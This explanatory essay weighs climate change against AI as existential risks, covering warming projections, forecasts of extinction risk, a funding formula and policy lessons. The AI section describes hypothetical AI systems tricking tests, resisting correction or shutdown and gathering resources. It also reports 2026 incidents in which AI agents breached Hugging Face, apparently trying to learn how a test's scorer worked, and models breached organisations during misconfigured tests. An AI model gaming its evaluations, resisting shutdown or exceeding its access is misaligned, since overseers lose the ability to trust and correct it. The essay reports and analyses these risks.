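# Climate change and AI risk as priorities: shared criticisms and the effects of existential-risk messages

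## What do the two warnings claim?

Climate change usually means the warming of the Earth that people cause, mostly by burning coal, oil and gas. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human thought, and several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all such work. Some scientists and campaigners warn that warming could cause civilisation to collapse. Some AI researchers, including people who run these companies, warn that AI could kill everyone. Because the two warnings sound alike, people often compare them. Some want to decide which problem should be funded first, others hope that people working on AI can learn from nearly forty years of climate politics, and many sceptics dismiss both warnings as end-of-the-world scares.

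In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) describes people who fear climate change and people who fear AI as two almost completely separate groups, both scientifically literate, with little real interaction between them.

Much of the confusion in the comparison comes from the word "existential". Strictly, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, even though people would live through it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a global scale from which humanity could still recover, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a large part of its population.

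Public speech is looser than this. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has warned that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares*. That could mean the end of some countries, but not human extinction. An essay in Salon ranks climate change as the "No. 1 existential threat to humanity" because of air pollution, heat waves and floods, which are all deadly but could not plausibly kill everybody. The essay uses existential framing, which means presenting a problem as a threat to the survival of humanity or civilisation rather than as a source of limited harms. People can apply that framing to a risk of any size.

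### What climate science projects, and what it leaves open

The Earth is now about 1.4°C warmer than it was before industrialisation. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who rate governments' climate plans, both publish widely quoted estimates of how much it is on course to warm by 2100. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's figures from October 2026. *Emissions Pathways*, last updated on 12 November 2026, gives Climate Action Tracker's.

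| What governments do | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep current policies, add nothing | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Meet those pledges and their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

The columns attach different probabilities to their figures. Climate Action Tracker's researchers give each of theirs a 50 per cent chance, so on current policies warming is as likely to be above 2.7°C as below it. UNEP uses a higher probability. Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026) quotes its statement that meeting the pledges would give a 66 per cent chance of staying within 2.6°C. Both estimates leave room for worse outcomes, and *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), an account of the UNEP findings on the Polish site GeekWeek, puts the risk of more than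 3.4°C at 10 per cent.

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, when it was 3.6°C under the policies in place at the time, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025). Most of the fall came early, and the group found little or no improvement in the four years to 2025.

Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that each extra tenth of a degree pushes another 140 million people into dangerous heat (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground*, 2026). If that rate held from 1.4°C to 2.7°C, which is a crude assumption, about 1.8 billion more people would face dangerous heat.

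Averages also hide tipping points, which are levels of warming past which part of the climate system starts to change in a way that feeds on itself and may not reverse even if temperatures later fall. The evidence is firmest for warm-water coral reefs. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* puts the reefs' threshold at about 1.2°C, which the world has already passed, and rates it more than 99 per cent likely that reefs will tip even if warming stops at 1.5°C. For the Amazon rainforest, which farmers and loggers are also clearing, it gives a range of 1.5 to 2°C.

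Scientists are much less sure about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps north-west Europe mild. The National Oceanography Centre's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* lists it as at risk of collapse below 2°C, with harsher European winters, disrupted monsoons and poorer harvests in much of the world. The detailed case study, however, calls the conditions for a collapse uncertain, because the observations do not go back far and the models have biases. It also says scientists cannot rule out that the ocean has already crossed the threshold. So scientists know least about one of the changes that would most damage the food supply. In Down To Earth's *Some climate tipping points are being studied far more than others*, a researcher who surveyed 20,736 publications on tipping elements cautions that a warming threshold "is not a timer"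 and reports that only 8.1 per cent of the publications explicitly examined features such as abruptness and irreversibility.

Losing the reefs, or the Atlantic circulation, would be a catastrophe in the sense defined above. The claim that warming could end civilisation is much stronger and needs its own argument. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) made the best-known scientific case for taking it seriously in *Climate Endgame*. They asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even eventual human extinction, and called the question "dangerously underexplored". They worry that warming could set off conflict, political instability or financial crisis, each making the next harder to contain, rather than that heat alone would cause collapse. That is why they could write that such "endgames" are possible at "even modest levels of warming", a line quoted in Common Dreams'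 *Scientists Say 'Catastrophic' Climate Scenarios--Including Human Extinction--Demand Further Study* (2022).

"Underexplored" describes the state of the research, though, and doesn't indicate how likely collapse is. The temperature projections are based on physics and a long record of measurements. But climate models can't determine whether states and food markets would keep functioning at 2.7°C, because that depends on what people do.

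### The argument about AI

The AI warning concerns systems more capable than today's, so its advocates offer a chain of reasoning where climate scientists can offer a projection. The reasoning starts with how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a modern system by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting it towards whatever scores well, rather than by writing out what it should aim at. Training produces a system whose behaviour reliably pushes towards some outcome, which is all "goal" means in this argument; the system need not have feelings. But the outcome may not be the one the engineers intended. A system trained to write code that passes tests may learn to write good code or to trick the tests, and the scores look the same in both cases. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the work of closing the gap between the outcome engineers intend and the one the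 system pushes towards.

A wrong goal in a weak AI system is a nuisance that engineers can fix by retraining the system once they notice. The worry is about a system that plans, persuades and hacks computers better than people do. Such a system would tend to resist correction and gather resources whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of money and computing power. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, add the practical worry that companies could give AI systems more autonomy, connect them to the internet, and tie them into power grids, stock markets and weapons. Loss of control means that nobody can shut off a misbehaving system any longer, as a company can today.

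Schliesser adds that once AI systems build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, people may be unable to follow the steps quickly enough to catch a threat while they can still act.

For loss of control to lead to extinction, an AI system would also need the means to kill everyone and a goal it could keep pursuing without us. Broad and Metz list sudden routes that people fear, such as a bioweapon or a global drone war, and a slow one in which AI hoards the world's economic resources until people lack food, housing or medicine. The system would not need malice to cause extinction, just as people who drain a marsh to build houses have nothing against the frogs.

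The misuse argument is shorter because the AI only has to supply skill to a person who already intends harm. The usual example is an unskilled person who makes a virus with help from an AI system. That could clearly be catastrophic, but to be existential the virus would have to reach practically everyone, including people on remote islands and in sealed bases, which is much harder to achieve.

Sceptics object to different parts of the argument. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such systems and that, if he had to choose, he would worry about a virus escaping from a laboratory rather than an AI. The Salon essay criticises the structure of the case, calling it "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals". That description fits any argument with many steps, since the conclusion can be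 no more probable than all the steps together. Defenders reply that the chain has several possible endings and only one has to come true. Much of the dispute is about whether the early links, unintended goals and resistance to control, already appear in real systems.

### How the warnings reached the public

- June 1988: James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was not natural variation. He was announcing that scientists had detected the problem, and he made no claim about human survival.
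- December 2015: at a conference in Paris, governments agreed to hold warming to well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, in the summary of the Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026).
- 2018–19: Greta Thunberg began her school strike in Sweden, activists in Britain founded Extinction Rebellion, and in May 2019 the House of Commons declared a "climate emergency". That November more than 11,000 scientists put their names to a warning in the same words.
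- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, signed it. The sentence does not mention climate change.
- July 2026: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traced it to a swarm of OpenAI's own agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own over many steps. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported that month.
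- September 2026: an Anthropic researcher quit the industry, citing fears, Broad and Metz report, that his company and its rivals were building machines that humans would be unable to control. Days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination, within the industry and between countries, on the speed of development.

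It took about thirty years from the detection of climate change for "emergency" to become an everyday word for it, although a conference in Toronto, also in June 1988, had already compared the possible consequences to nuclear war. With AI, the extinction claim made headlines three years before the break-ins did. Those break-ins bear on the early steps of the argument. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. That looks a lot like a goal that nobody intended, but it is still a long way from a system that people cannot switch off, and further from one that could kill them.

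### From manageable harm to certain doom

Neither warning has a single version. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, told reporters in October 2026 that cutting emissions by 18 per cent by 2030 and 69 per cent by 2040 was the only way back to a world that is "still largely manageable without major impacts". A year earlier Hare had said that a world at 2.6°C "means global disaster", and his description of it in Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025) included the end of agriculture in Britain and across Europe. Both could be right, because Andersen was describing a future with deep cuts and Hare a future without them. By contrast, Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, argued in *Deep Adaptation* (2018) that society's collapse in the near term was already inevitable, catastrophe probable and extinction possible.

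On AI, Amodei takes roughly the same position as Andersen. He thinks the danger is grave but that companies and governments can manage it if they slow down and check each other's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also make a conditional claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They regard extinction as close to certain if somebody builds a superhuman system with anything like present methods, and they want governments to stop anyone from doing so. Critics who overlook the condition mistake the title for a prophecy like Bendell's.

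### Partisan gap and polarisation

The wider public's views vary too, and pollsters often break them down by party. A partisan gap is the difference between the percentages of two parties' supporters, or of liberals and conservatives, who hold a view. Polarisation is the widening of that gap over time.

Suppose 60 per cent of party A's supporters and 50 per cent of party B's call a problem serious, a gap of 10 points. Twenty years later, the figure is 85 per cent in party A and still 50 per cent in party B, a gap of 35 points. The public has polarised by 25 points, but only because party A's supporters grew more worried. Someone who saw only the second poll might wrongly conclude that alarming messages had driven party B's supporters away. If the gap had been 35 points in both years, the parties would have been just as divided at the end, but the public would not have polarised.

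## Which danger is greater, and which should come first?

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies today's AI systems, left Google and began to warn the public about the technology. In an interview for Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he said AI could pose a "more urgent" threat to humanity than climate change. In the longer quotation in Das's *AI is a more urgent risk than climate change* (2023), he calls climate change "a huge risk too" and says only that AI "might end up being more urgent". Within three days, the headline of Daniel's *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023) had dropped the "might" and replaced "more urgent" with "bigger".

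A danger can be more urgent without being bigger, because it will arrive sooner or because nobody knows what to do about it. Hinton said of climate change, "You just stop burning carbon", whereas with AI "it's not all that clear what you should do".

People who rank the two dangers may be asking how likely each is to end humanity, or where an extra billion dollars or an extra career would do the most good. The answers can differ. Someone could think AI is far more likely than climate change to kill everyone and still give to climate projects, because solar panels are known to cut emissions and nobody is sure how to reduce the risk from AI.

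### How likely is each to end humanity?

The best-known figures come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI contributing more than half of that risk and climate change very little. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that these personal estimates are neither precise nor completely objective, and should only "show the right order of magnitude".

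The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, has made its own guesses about extinction from warming in *Climate change*. In October 2024, it gave a loose range for AI in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*.

The largest organised attempt in this group was a tournament held from June to October 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams for cash prizes and had to explain their forecasts to one another. The institute hoped the two groups would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives each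 group's median forecast for AI.

Hinton has since expressed his worry as a number, which appears in Chatonsky's *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026).

| Danger | Who and when | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% |
| Climate | 80,000 Hours, about 2024 | Extinction directly from warming | Under 0.0001% |
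| Climate | 80,000 Hours, about 2024 | Extinction because warming worsens other dangers | About 0.01% |
| AI | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% |
| AI | Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI | 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Existential catastrophe this century | "single or even double-digit" per cent |
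| AI | Hinton, reported in 2026 | Extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |

Ord and 80,000 Hours each give figures for both dangers, and both put AI far ahead. Their figures differ partly because Ord's 0.1% for climate change includes futures in which people survive in a permanently ruined world, while 80,000 Hours counts only extinction. *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* cautions readers against confusing these two outcomes.

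The AI estimates from 2020 to 2024 are now dated. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Ord wrote his book before anyone outside a few laboratories had used a large language model. Hinton's figure is more recent, but it is one man's opinion.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since resolved, which gives a partial check on the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems did much better than either group had expected on three tests of AI ability, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The experts had put the probability of the actual scores at 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent respectively, and the superforecasters had put it at 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. The superforecasters, who thought extinction less likely than the experts did, had therefore underestimated AI progress more.

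That is only a modest reason to doubt the 0.38%. Faster progress brings powerful systems closer, but it isn't evidence of what they would do. And the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Where the one-in-a-million figure comes from

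The researchers at 80,000 Hours reach their figure of "under 0.0001%" by starting from a world far hotter than the one governments are heading for, in which people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever recover. That would probably warm the planet by about 7°C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9°C by 2100. They then add a contested finding that clouds over the oceans could break up at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which would bring the total to about 13°C.

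At 13°C of warming, people in the tropics could not work outdoors for most of the year. One expert the researchers consulted guessed that droughts and failed harvests would kill hundreds of millions of people. But much of the land would still be cool enough to live on. If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by around 80 metres by the highest estimate the researchers found, and most land would stay above it. Extinction would need something even worse, and they guess that the chance of warming on that scale is below one in a million.

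The 0.01% estimate for indirect extinction risk has much less support. The researchers take the direct figure and guess that climate change adds "at most a few orders of magnitude" more by worsening other dangers. An earlier version of the same profile put the direct risk at about one in 10,000 and the indirect risk at one in 1,000. Critics of that version objected that nothing links the two estimates, since warming might have almost no chance of killing everyone by itself and still make a nuclear war much more likely. That objection seems right, and it also applies to the revised figures.

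In *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after *The Precipice* appeared, Ord judged that the climate risk had fallen, because projected emissions were lower and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the planet responds to them. In the online discussion, one contributor pointed to the long run of record heat and suggested that "mixed" might describe the climate news better.

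### Physical models and expert judgement

Climate projections rest on physics and measurements, so scientists can attach probabilities to them and use measurements to dispute those probabilities. Kemp and colleagues cite estimates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. If carbon dioxide doubles, the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C of warming, with an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C.

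Nobody can do the same for AI, because no superhuman system has ever existed and there is no record of how often such systems turn against people. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent reflects how convincing he finds a chain of argument. The superforecasters found it much less convincing, and his estimate is at least 26 times theirs. No measurement available today could show which estimate is more accurate.

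Estimates of climate risk also depend on judgement, because the models can't predict how societies would cope. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, although it is based on good physics.

Some people argue that uncertainty should make us worry more about climate change, since the models might be wrong and underrating a catastrophe does more harm than overrating one. 80,000 Hours answers that this argument also applies to AI, probably with more force, because scientists have put far more work into modelling the climate, which leaves less room for bad surprises there.

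Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, calls climate change the "stronger known risk" and AI an uncertain one that could turn out to be dominant. He thinks governments should treat climate change as an urgent certainty and spend on reducing AI risk as a bet against the worst irreversible outcome. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't help governments decide how much to spend on AI risk.

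### The case for taking climate collapse seriously

*Climate Endgame*, the 2022 paper on societal collapse, gives no probability of extinction, but Kemp and colleagues give reasons for concern. Climate shifts contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to all five great mass extinctions. Warming could help cause epidemics and wars, and harvests and water supplies could fail together, starting a cascade of crises. Warming could also leave people too weak to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

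They also quantify some of the pressures. About 30 million people now live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. With fairly high emissions and population growth, around 2 billion people would live in such heat by 2070, many of them in states that are already unstable. The chance that the main maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their production in any given year rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C.

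Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied within weeks in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They agreed that scientists should study the worst cases, but denied that scientists neglect them. They found that about half of the mentions of scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts concerned two very high emissions pathways that researchers now widely consider implausible. The pathway behind the figure of 2 billion people assumes a world in 2100 that relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. On a more plausible high pathway, the world warms by 2.1 to 3.5°C, which economists expect to cost between 2 and 15 per cent of global output in 2100. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries.

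They also warned of political consequences, noting that fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which turned out to be exaggerated, helped persuade several governments to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accepted that emissions on those pathways look unlikely, but argued that the same temperatures could still arrive if the planet responds more strongly than expected or people go on emitting for longer. More importantly, they said their critics had confused high warming with catastrophe. The outcome depends on emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, how fragile societies are, and how people react, and catastrophe could start at any of these five points. If each has a 99 per cent chance of turning out without catastrophe, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, which leaves about a 5 per cent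 chance of catastrophe.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 99 per cent is an assumption. If it were 99.9 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5 per cent. A more serious problem is that the sum treats each of the five as enough to cause a disaster alone, when a climate catastrophe would usually need several to go wrong together, such as strong warming, a fragile society and a bad response. If all five had to fail, and each did so independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance would be one in ten billion. The actual chance lies somewhere between these extremes, because a failure at one point makes the next more likely. The sum therefore shows how small risks can add up, but it can't be used to estimate the risk of climate catastrophe.

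In the same reply, they remark that even superforecasters cannot accurately predict geopolitical events more than a year ahead. They meant this as a warning against confident reassurance about the climate, but it equally undermines any estimate, high or low, of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

### Would warming cause a great war?

Much of the remaining case for ranking climate change highly rests on war and migration. The researchers at 80,000 Hours take this case seriously and cite an IPCC estimate that half a metre of sea-level rise would displace 72 million people if governments did nothing, though dikes and similar works could reduce that to under half a million. At 6°C of warming, heat alone could force hundreds of millions to move. They also mention that India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, might come into conflict over scarcer water in Kashmir.

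They answer that people who fear such a war should work on preventing it directly, for instance by reducing the chance of an accidental launch. Climate work already gets plenty of money, and any effect it has on peace depends on a long chain of causes. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, though it assumes that direct work on preventing war achieves something.

John Halstead, a researcher who published a book-length report on climate change and the long-term future in 2022, doubts that climate change would lead to a war that threatens civilisation. He thinks such a war would be between the United States and China or Russia. Scholars usually trace the danger of these wars to one power overtaking another, to promises to defend disputed places such as Taiwan, and to false alarms about a nuclear attack. Halstead finds it hard to see how climate change would contribute. He points out that bad economic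 policy also makes countries poorer and angrier, yet nobody ranks it among the causes of extinction. His argument is stronger for the United States and China than for India and Pakistan, whose disputes include shared rivers.

### What the economic models leave out

Halstead's main reply to the pessimists comes from economics. He argues that if warming were going to bring down civilisation, somebody who had added up its effects should have noticed. Takakura and colleagues added up the effects of warming on harvests, hunger, heat deaths, working hours, power generation and floods, and converted them all into money, including harm to health. The total was roughly 2 per cent of world output in 2100 at about 2.7°C, and 5 to 10 per cent at about 4.4°C.

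These losses are relative to a 2100 without climate change, rather than today. If the world economy grows severalfold by then, people in a hotter world will be somewhat less rich than they could have been, but still much richer than people now. Halstead adds that the Earth has warmed by nearly a degree since 1980 while living standards have risen steeply.

Other economists estimate larger losses by measuring how output has varied with past weather and projecting that pattern forwards, rather than adding up separate harms. 80,000 Hours puts the typical loss from this approach at around 20 per cent of output, but it also cites a reanalysis of one prominent model whose 95 per cent range ran from a loss of 84 per cent to a gain of 359 per cent, which is too wide to tell us much. Halstead says that even the well-known model with the largest losses doesn't predict that people will be poorer in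 2100 than today.

Halstead's opponents reply that the models omit war and mass migration, which are what would bring about a collapse. A model can't be used to estimate the likelihood of something it leaves out. Halstead's side answers that wars and migrations need a cause, and that harvests and incomes only slightly lower than they would have been would do little to set off a cascade. But the losses may look small only because the models ignore cascades, which would make this answer circular.

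Both points have merit. The economic work makes it hard to believe that 3°C of warming would directly cause global starvation, and anyone who claims it would should now explain how. But the work doesn't rule out a sudden shock, such as several failed harvests in one year followed by bans on food exports, because its models mostly deal in averages. It supports a low probability of collapse, but there is no good way to estimate how low.

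The ordinary harm from climate change is still large. The World Health Organization has projected 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, according to 80,000 Hours. The same article cites R. Daniel Bressler's estimate that heat alone would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and 9 million if it stops at 2.4°C. Someone who cares more about preventing almost certain deaths than about preventing a disaster that may never happen has a good reason to put climate first, even if they don't believe it could end civilisation.

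### Where would the next billion dollars do most good?

A large problem is not always the best place for extra money. If thousands of capable people already work on it, they have probably taken the easy opportunities. 80,000 Hours and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, therefore judge problems on scale, tractability and neglectedness together. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem would go away if spending rose by a given percentage. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem receives relative to its size. When little is spent on a problem, an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase.

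For a risk of extinction, the three can be put into one rough formula:

Gain per extra $1bn ≈ R × e / S

R is the risk, e is the share of it that doubling spending would remove, and S is current spending in billions of dollars. An extra $1bn raises spending by a fraction 1/S. Since doubling spending removes a share e of the risk, the extra $1bn removes a share of about e/S, which lowers the risk by about eR/S.

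All the inputs below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| | Climate change | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of extinction (R) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share removed by doubling spending (e) | 10% | 1% |
| Current spending (S) | $10bn | $0.5bn |
| Fall in risk per extra $1bn | 0.001 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

AI risk is a higher priority than climate change by a factor of 100. The risk is 50 times as large and receives one-twentieth of the funding, which gives a factor of 1,000, but money is ten times as effective when spent on climate change.

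The formula slightly overstates AI's lead over climate, because it assumes that the second half-billion dollars spent on AI does as much good as the first. An extra $1bn would triple AI spending in this example. If each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk, the AI gain falls to about 0.08 points and the climate gain rises to about 0.0014. AI still comes first, but its lead shrinks to a factor of just under 60.

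Changing e can erase AI's lead even if the size of the danger stays the same. Suppose doubling AI spending would remove 0.01 per cent of the risk instead of 1 per cent. The gain would then be 5% × 0.01% / 0.5, or 0.001 percentage points, the same as for climate.

It may be impossible to tell whether the right figure is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. For climate, a funder can check whether a project cut emissions, and decades of experience show which policies and technologies work. 80,000 Hours accepts that this makes climate easier to work on than AI. For AI, as Chatonsky notes, researchers still have no reliable way to verify that a highly capable system has the goals they intended, so they could spend a billion dollars without knowing whether the risk had changed. If nobody knows what to do about AI, as Hinton has remarked, then e is lower in this formula, which counts against spending the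 next billion there, even though his remark sounds like a reason for alarm.

### What if deaths short of extinction count?

The example so far gives no weight to a disaster that kills 100 million people but leaves everyone else alive. To see what difference that makes, we can set e for AI at 0.1 per cent, between the two values above. If only extinction counts, the gain from AI is still ten times the gain from climate. With 8 billion people alive, AI's gain of 0.01 percentage points is worth 800,000 lives on average, and climate's gain of 0.001 points is worth 80,000.

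Now suppose that warming will kill 100 million people this century without threatening extinction, and that doubling climate spending would prevent a tenth of those deaths. An extra $1bn would then prevent about a million of them. This raises climate's total to 1.08 million lives, against 800,000 for AI, so climate now ranks first.

The 100 million is also invented, and is somewhat above Bressler's estimate for a world at 4.1°C. Using his estimate of 9 million deaths at 2.4°C instead would reduce climate's total to 170,000, and AI's total would still be higher. A full count would also have to include AI disasters that humanity survives, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus.

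The moral question of whether to count future generations matters more here than any of these numbers. The sum counts only people alive now. If one also counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, preventing extinction matters more than preventing almost any number of deaths from which humanity could recover, and AI again becomes the top priority. 80,000 Hours counts these future people, but many others don't or give them much less weight, so two people could accept every estimate in this section and still disagree about where the money should go.

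### What the two fields really spend

The most recent figure for worldwide climate spending that 80,000 Hours cited in October 2024 was $1.265 trillion a year, almost double the $640 billion of 2019/20. The figure comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group that tracks such spending, and includes companies' for-profit investments, for example in wind and solar farms. Even so, the IPCC has called for three to six times as much.

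The spending figures for AI are poor. In about 2020 to 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that $10 million to $50 million a year was spent on reducing risks from AI, which is surely too low now. Governments have since opened AI safety institutes, although Chatonsky calls them underfunded and says the researchers working on alignment would fit in one conference hall.

Dividing the climate total by the AI figure gives a ratio of at least 25,000, but that compares commercial investment in power stations with a small research field. It is fairer to compare climate philanthropy with the work on AI risk. Philanthropists give between $5 billion and $10 billion a year to climate, by the same profile's count, which is 100 to 1,000 times its figure for AI. Setting S in the formula at $1,265bn instead of $10bn makes the next climate dollar look more than 120 times less useful. For a donor choosing between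 small charities, the philanthropic total is often more relevant, because a billion dollars that a utility spends on wind turbines doesn't fund a campaign for better energy laws.

AI risk gets much less money by any of these counts, and this was a major reason 80,000 Hours removed climate change from its list of most pressing problems in 2024. It also cited the fall in projected warming and the low risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change should receive more than it does, and it wasn't telling governments to move money from climate to AI. Its advice was about what one more person should do, given what everyone else is already doing, and the 100,000th person to join a field usually adds less than the 100th.

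Some people who put AI first also argue from timing. The worst effects of warming will probably come after 2050. If very powerful AI arrives before then, either it will have gone badly wrong, and the climate will no longer matter, or it will have made removing carbon from the air much cheaper. This argument should persuade only those who already expect such systems soon. Anyone who agrees with Oren Etzioni that they are very far away has no reason to wait for them.

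The ranking of whole problems is also a poor guide to the value of any particular project. Climate work includes both crowded areas and neglected ones, such as research on how warming could contribute to other catastrophes, and some AI safety projects will achieve nothing. A donor who finds an unusually good climate project may do more good by funding it than by funding an average AI project, even if every number in the invented table were true.

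## What lessons does climate change hold for AI risk?

People who argue about AI often look to climate change for guidance because it is the best-documented case of scientists warning about a global danger decades ahead. They disagree about what went wrong. Some think governments ignored a good warning, so the lesson for AI is to act early. Others think campaigners exaggerated the warning, so the lesson is to avoid talk of catastrophe. Still others think governments heard the warning but could not agree on who should pay, so the lesson is to prepare for a political fight.

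### Acting on an early warning

Bill McKibben, whose *The End of Nature* (1989) was one of the first books on global warming for general readers, signed the extinction statement about AI in 2023. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom*, an article hostile to both campaigns, quotes him as saying that the world had failed to heed the early climate warnings 35 years before, so "it would be smart to actually think this one through". Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology* reports that, thirty years after his book came out, he was already listing AI with global warming and genetic engineering as a self-inflicted threat to humanity.

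Writers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, make the same argument. The Dossier quotes their phrase "collective failure to heed climate warnings", which they offer as a lesson for AI. The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, told the Columbia Journalism Review that AI warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the possible downsides seriously.

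Delay has made climate change harder to limit, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and a new coal plant runs for decades. We can learn from this precedent how much harm delay does when a warning is true, but not whether the warning about AI is true. The fear of overpopulation that helped bring about forced sterilisations was also an early warning, and anyone who starts from that precedent would draw the opposite lesson, that acting early can do harm. McKibben's request that we think AI through is still reasonable, since doing so takes little effort, but a case for halting AI development needs more support than a precedent.

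Littlejohn, in *Society Is Not Software*, gives a reason to act early that doesn't depend on climate or on any probability of doom. A government adviser had told him that officials should let AI spread and then legislate against each harm as it appeared. AI companies work in a similar way, releasing a model, watching what goes wrong and correcting the next one. Littlejohn replies that this suits software, which engineers can patch, but that a society is much easier to break than to repair. So he thinks people who want to change society should have to show that the change is safe.

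The organisers of the 2023 statement preferred nuclear weapons to climate change as a precedent. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compares AI to the atomic bomb and says that the world "has successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war. This example suits a campaign for global cooperation better than the climate talks do. The philosopher Eric Schliesser is less confident about it, saying it would be nice if governance explained why people dread nuclear war less than they did.

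### The case against catastrophism

Oren Cass, a conservative American policy writer, thinks climate campaigners went wrong by predicting the end of civilisation. He accepts the physical science. As he explains in *Surely Climate Catastrophists Have a Better Argument Than This*, he assumed 3 to 4°C of warming this century for a 2017 Foreign Affairs essay and took the IPCC's reports as the best summary of the evidence. He denied that this amounted to a catastrophe.

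Cass gave a fuller argument the same year in *How to Worry About Climate Change*, which uses the term "worrying problem" for one that is forecasted, irreversible and pervasive. The case for acting on such a problem rests on damage that has not happened yet. Once the damage arrives, it is too late to prevent, and it could spread to almost every part of society. Climate change fits all three criteria, but so do pandemics, the failure of antibiotics, falling birth rates and hostile superhuman AI. These can't all be the greatest challenge of the age, so anyone who singles one out should explain what makes it worse than the others.

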